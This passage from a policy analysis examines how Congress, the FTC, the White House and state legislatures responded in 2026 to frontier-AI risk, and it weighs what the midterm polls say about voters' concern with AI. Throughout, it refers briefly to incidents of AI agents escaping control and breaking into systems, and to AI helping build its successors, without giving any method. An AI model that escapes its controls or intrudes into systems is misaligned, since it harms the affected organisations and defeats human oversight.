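The ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, included the two who wrote the FRONTIER Act. They argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to make public. But some of the bills they recommended had little to do with escaped agents. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists one on disclosing training data and another on AI's environmental impacts. Kingdon's theory of agendas predicts this, because advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whichever problem has become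 urgent. The House then began its election recess a day early, without voting on any of the bills.

The FTC is investigating whether AI companies committed unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). News broke on 15 October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas sought marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. State attorneys general had used the same kind of consumer-protection law against chatbot companies. Such law suits a case about misleading parents better than one about escaped agents. The FTC could penalize a company for overstating its safeguards, but consumer-protection law sets no standard for how safe a frontier model must be.

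It is also unclear whether the July incidents prompted the probe. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the agency opened it in the summer, and the New York Post said at the end of September that it had been under way for months. The probe could therefore have begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

The White House accord was the administration's alternative to legislation. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump said it was "morally" binding. The outside auditor is a real concession from an administration that had opposed Utah's frontier bill outright, but a company could dismiss its auditor and leave the accord without breaking any law. The FTC confirmed its probe the next day (Ruberry,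 *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026), so the administration was asking companies to police themselves while one of its agencies investigated them.

The House caucus, an informal group of members, can endorse bills but not send them to the floor. It plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members after a serious AI incident. Those briefings could help members pass legislation after a future near miss, before interest fades. The caucus's launch announcement lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security as its concerns, and doesn't mention children.

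Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, and one of the three co-chairs is also a Republican. Three of the seven represent Utah, where the White House had helped stop HB 286 in February. Joining a caucus commits a member to very little, but these Republicans publicly associated themselves with a subject their president had dismissed.

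### What came before July

The incidents can't explain the whole revival of frontier safety law, because much of it came before them. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the first half of the year. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, but its safety rules came from their draft of 4 June.

The federal government had also started to restrict individual models based on their capabilities, without waiting for an accident. Nolan reported at the end of July that the administration had spent two months limiting the release of frontier systems, with few rules or explanations. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

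The incidents made an existing effort to address catastrophic risk more urgent and somewhat more ambitious. Hawley's investigation, the House letter and the caucus all cited the break-ins as a reason to act. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, outlined in November, would expand incident reporting and cover AI systems that help build their successors, the danger that had most worried the employees. She could have reached these ideas without the incidents, but they gave her a concrete example of what companies should have to report.

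### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one.

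The resulting figure of 56% cannot show how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk, because the question measured the subject's importance to voters, not their reasons or which side they took. Voters could call the subject crucial because they worried about electricity bills, job losses, companion chatbots or the Hugging Face break-in, or because they wanted more data centers.

Power bills and local land use probably account for much of the result. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. In one survey he cites, voters' most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each). The "AI harms" answer combines worries about jobs, children and catastrophe.

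A survey from August asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the survey team's article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. The low figure for utility costs shows how much the answers depend on whether a pollster offers a list of reasons. In both surveys, no more than about one in seven people gave AI itself as their reason.

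Voters' views of data centers are somewhat related to their views of AI. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. But the voters who saw AI as harmful could again have had almost any kind of harm in mind.

The 56% figure may also overstate how much the subject affected votes. Lundry describes an experiment in which pollsters randomly split a sample of registered voters in half. They asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI, which had an interest in playing down the issue, paid for the survey. Random assignment makes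 the gap hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show which wording was more accurate.

The cost of living and government corruption mattered more to voters, and about nine in ten called each a crucial or major factor. An exit poll could have measured concern about catastrophe by listing it separately from jobs, energy prices and harm to children. Without such a question, members of the new Congress can claim a mandate for whichever AI law they already prefer.

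The change in party control may matter more than the poll. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and all three states that had passed frontier safety laws were run by Democrats. In Congress, the incoming majority plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but it also plans to investigate Nvidia, chip exports to China, surveillance and data centers. Catastrophic risk may therefore compete for hearings more with those subjects than with child safety. Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own authority.

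### Whether child-safety lawmaking slowed

State lawmaking on child safety did not slow after escaped AI agents filled the news, which suggests that child safety and catastrophic risk were not competing for a fixed amount of attention. California enacted Adam's Law, which requires audits of chatbots, in September, and New York enacted its ban on "unsafe" features for minors in October. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News noted that Governor Hochul signed the New York law amid growing warnings about existential risk from AI. The October lawsuits against OpenAI combined the two subjects, using the Hugging Face break-in to support cases that were largely about children.

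One reply is that these bills were already well advanced. Adam's Law had passed the California Senate by 20 May, and Common Sense Media had worked with legislators on the New York bill all year. Legislators rarely abandon a popular bill just before an election because another subject has become urgent. Hochul, who was running for reelection, also had a reason to sign before voters went to the polls instead of waiting until December, as she had with the RAISE Act.

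The reply is right that neither signature shows much about how legislators divided their attention after July. But legislators were still revising Adam's Law, including its rules on audits and notices to parents, while the incidents were in the news. This suggests that child safety and catastrophic risk were not simply competing for attention, though the evidence comes from only one legislature.

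In Congress, by contrast, none of the main federal child-safety bills is known to have advanced by a vote after the House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June. A long recess and the Senate's dispute over preemption explain the delay better than competition from frontier-safety bills, because the FRONTIER Act didn't get a vote either.

The 2027 state sessions will be a better test, since legislators will have written many of the bills after the summer's incidents. If chatbot bills fall far below the 98 that the Future of Privacy Forum had counted by March 2026 while frontier bills multiply, the two subjects may compete after all. Utah will be especially informative because Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill there. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.
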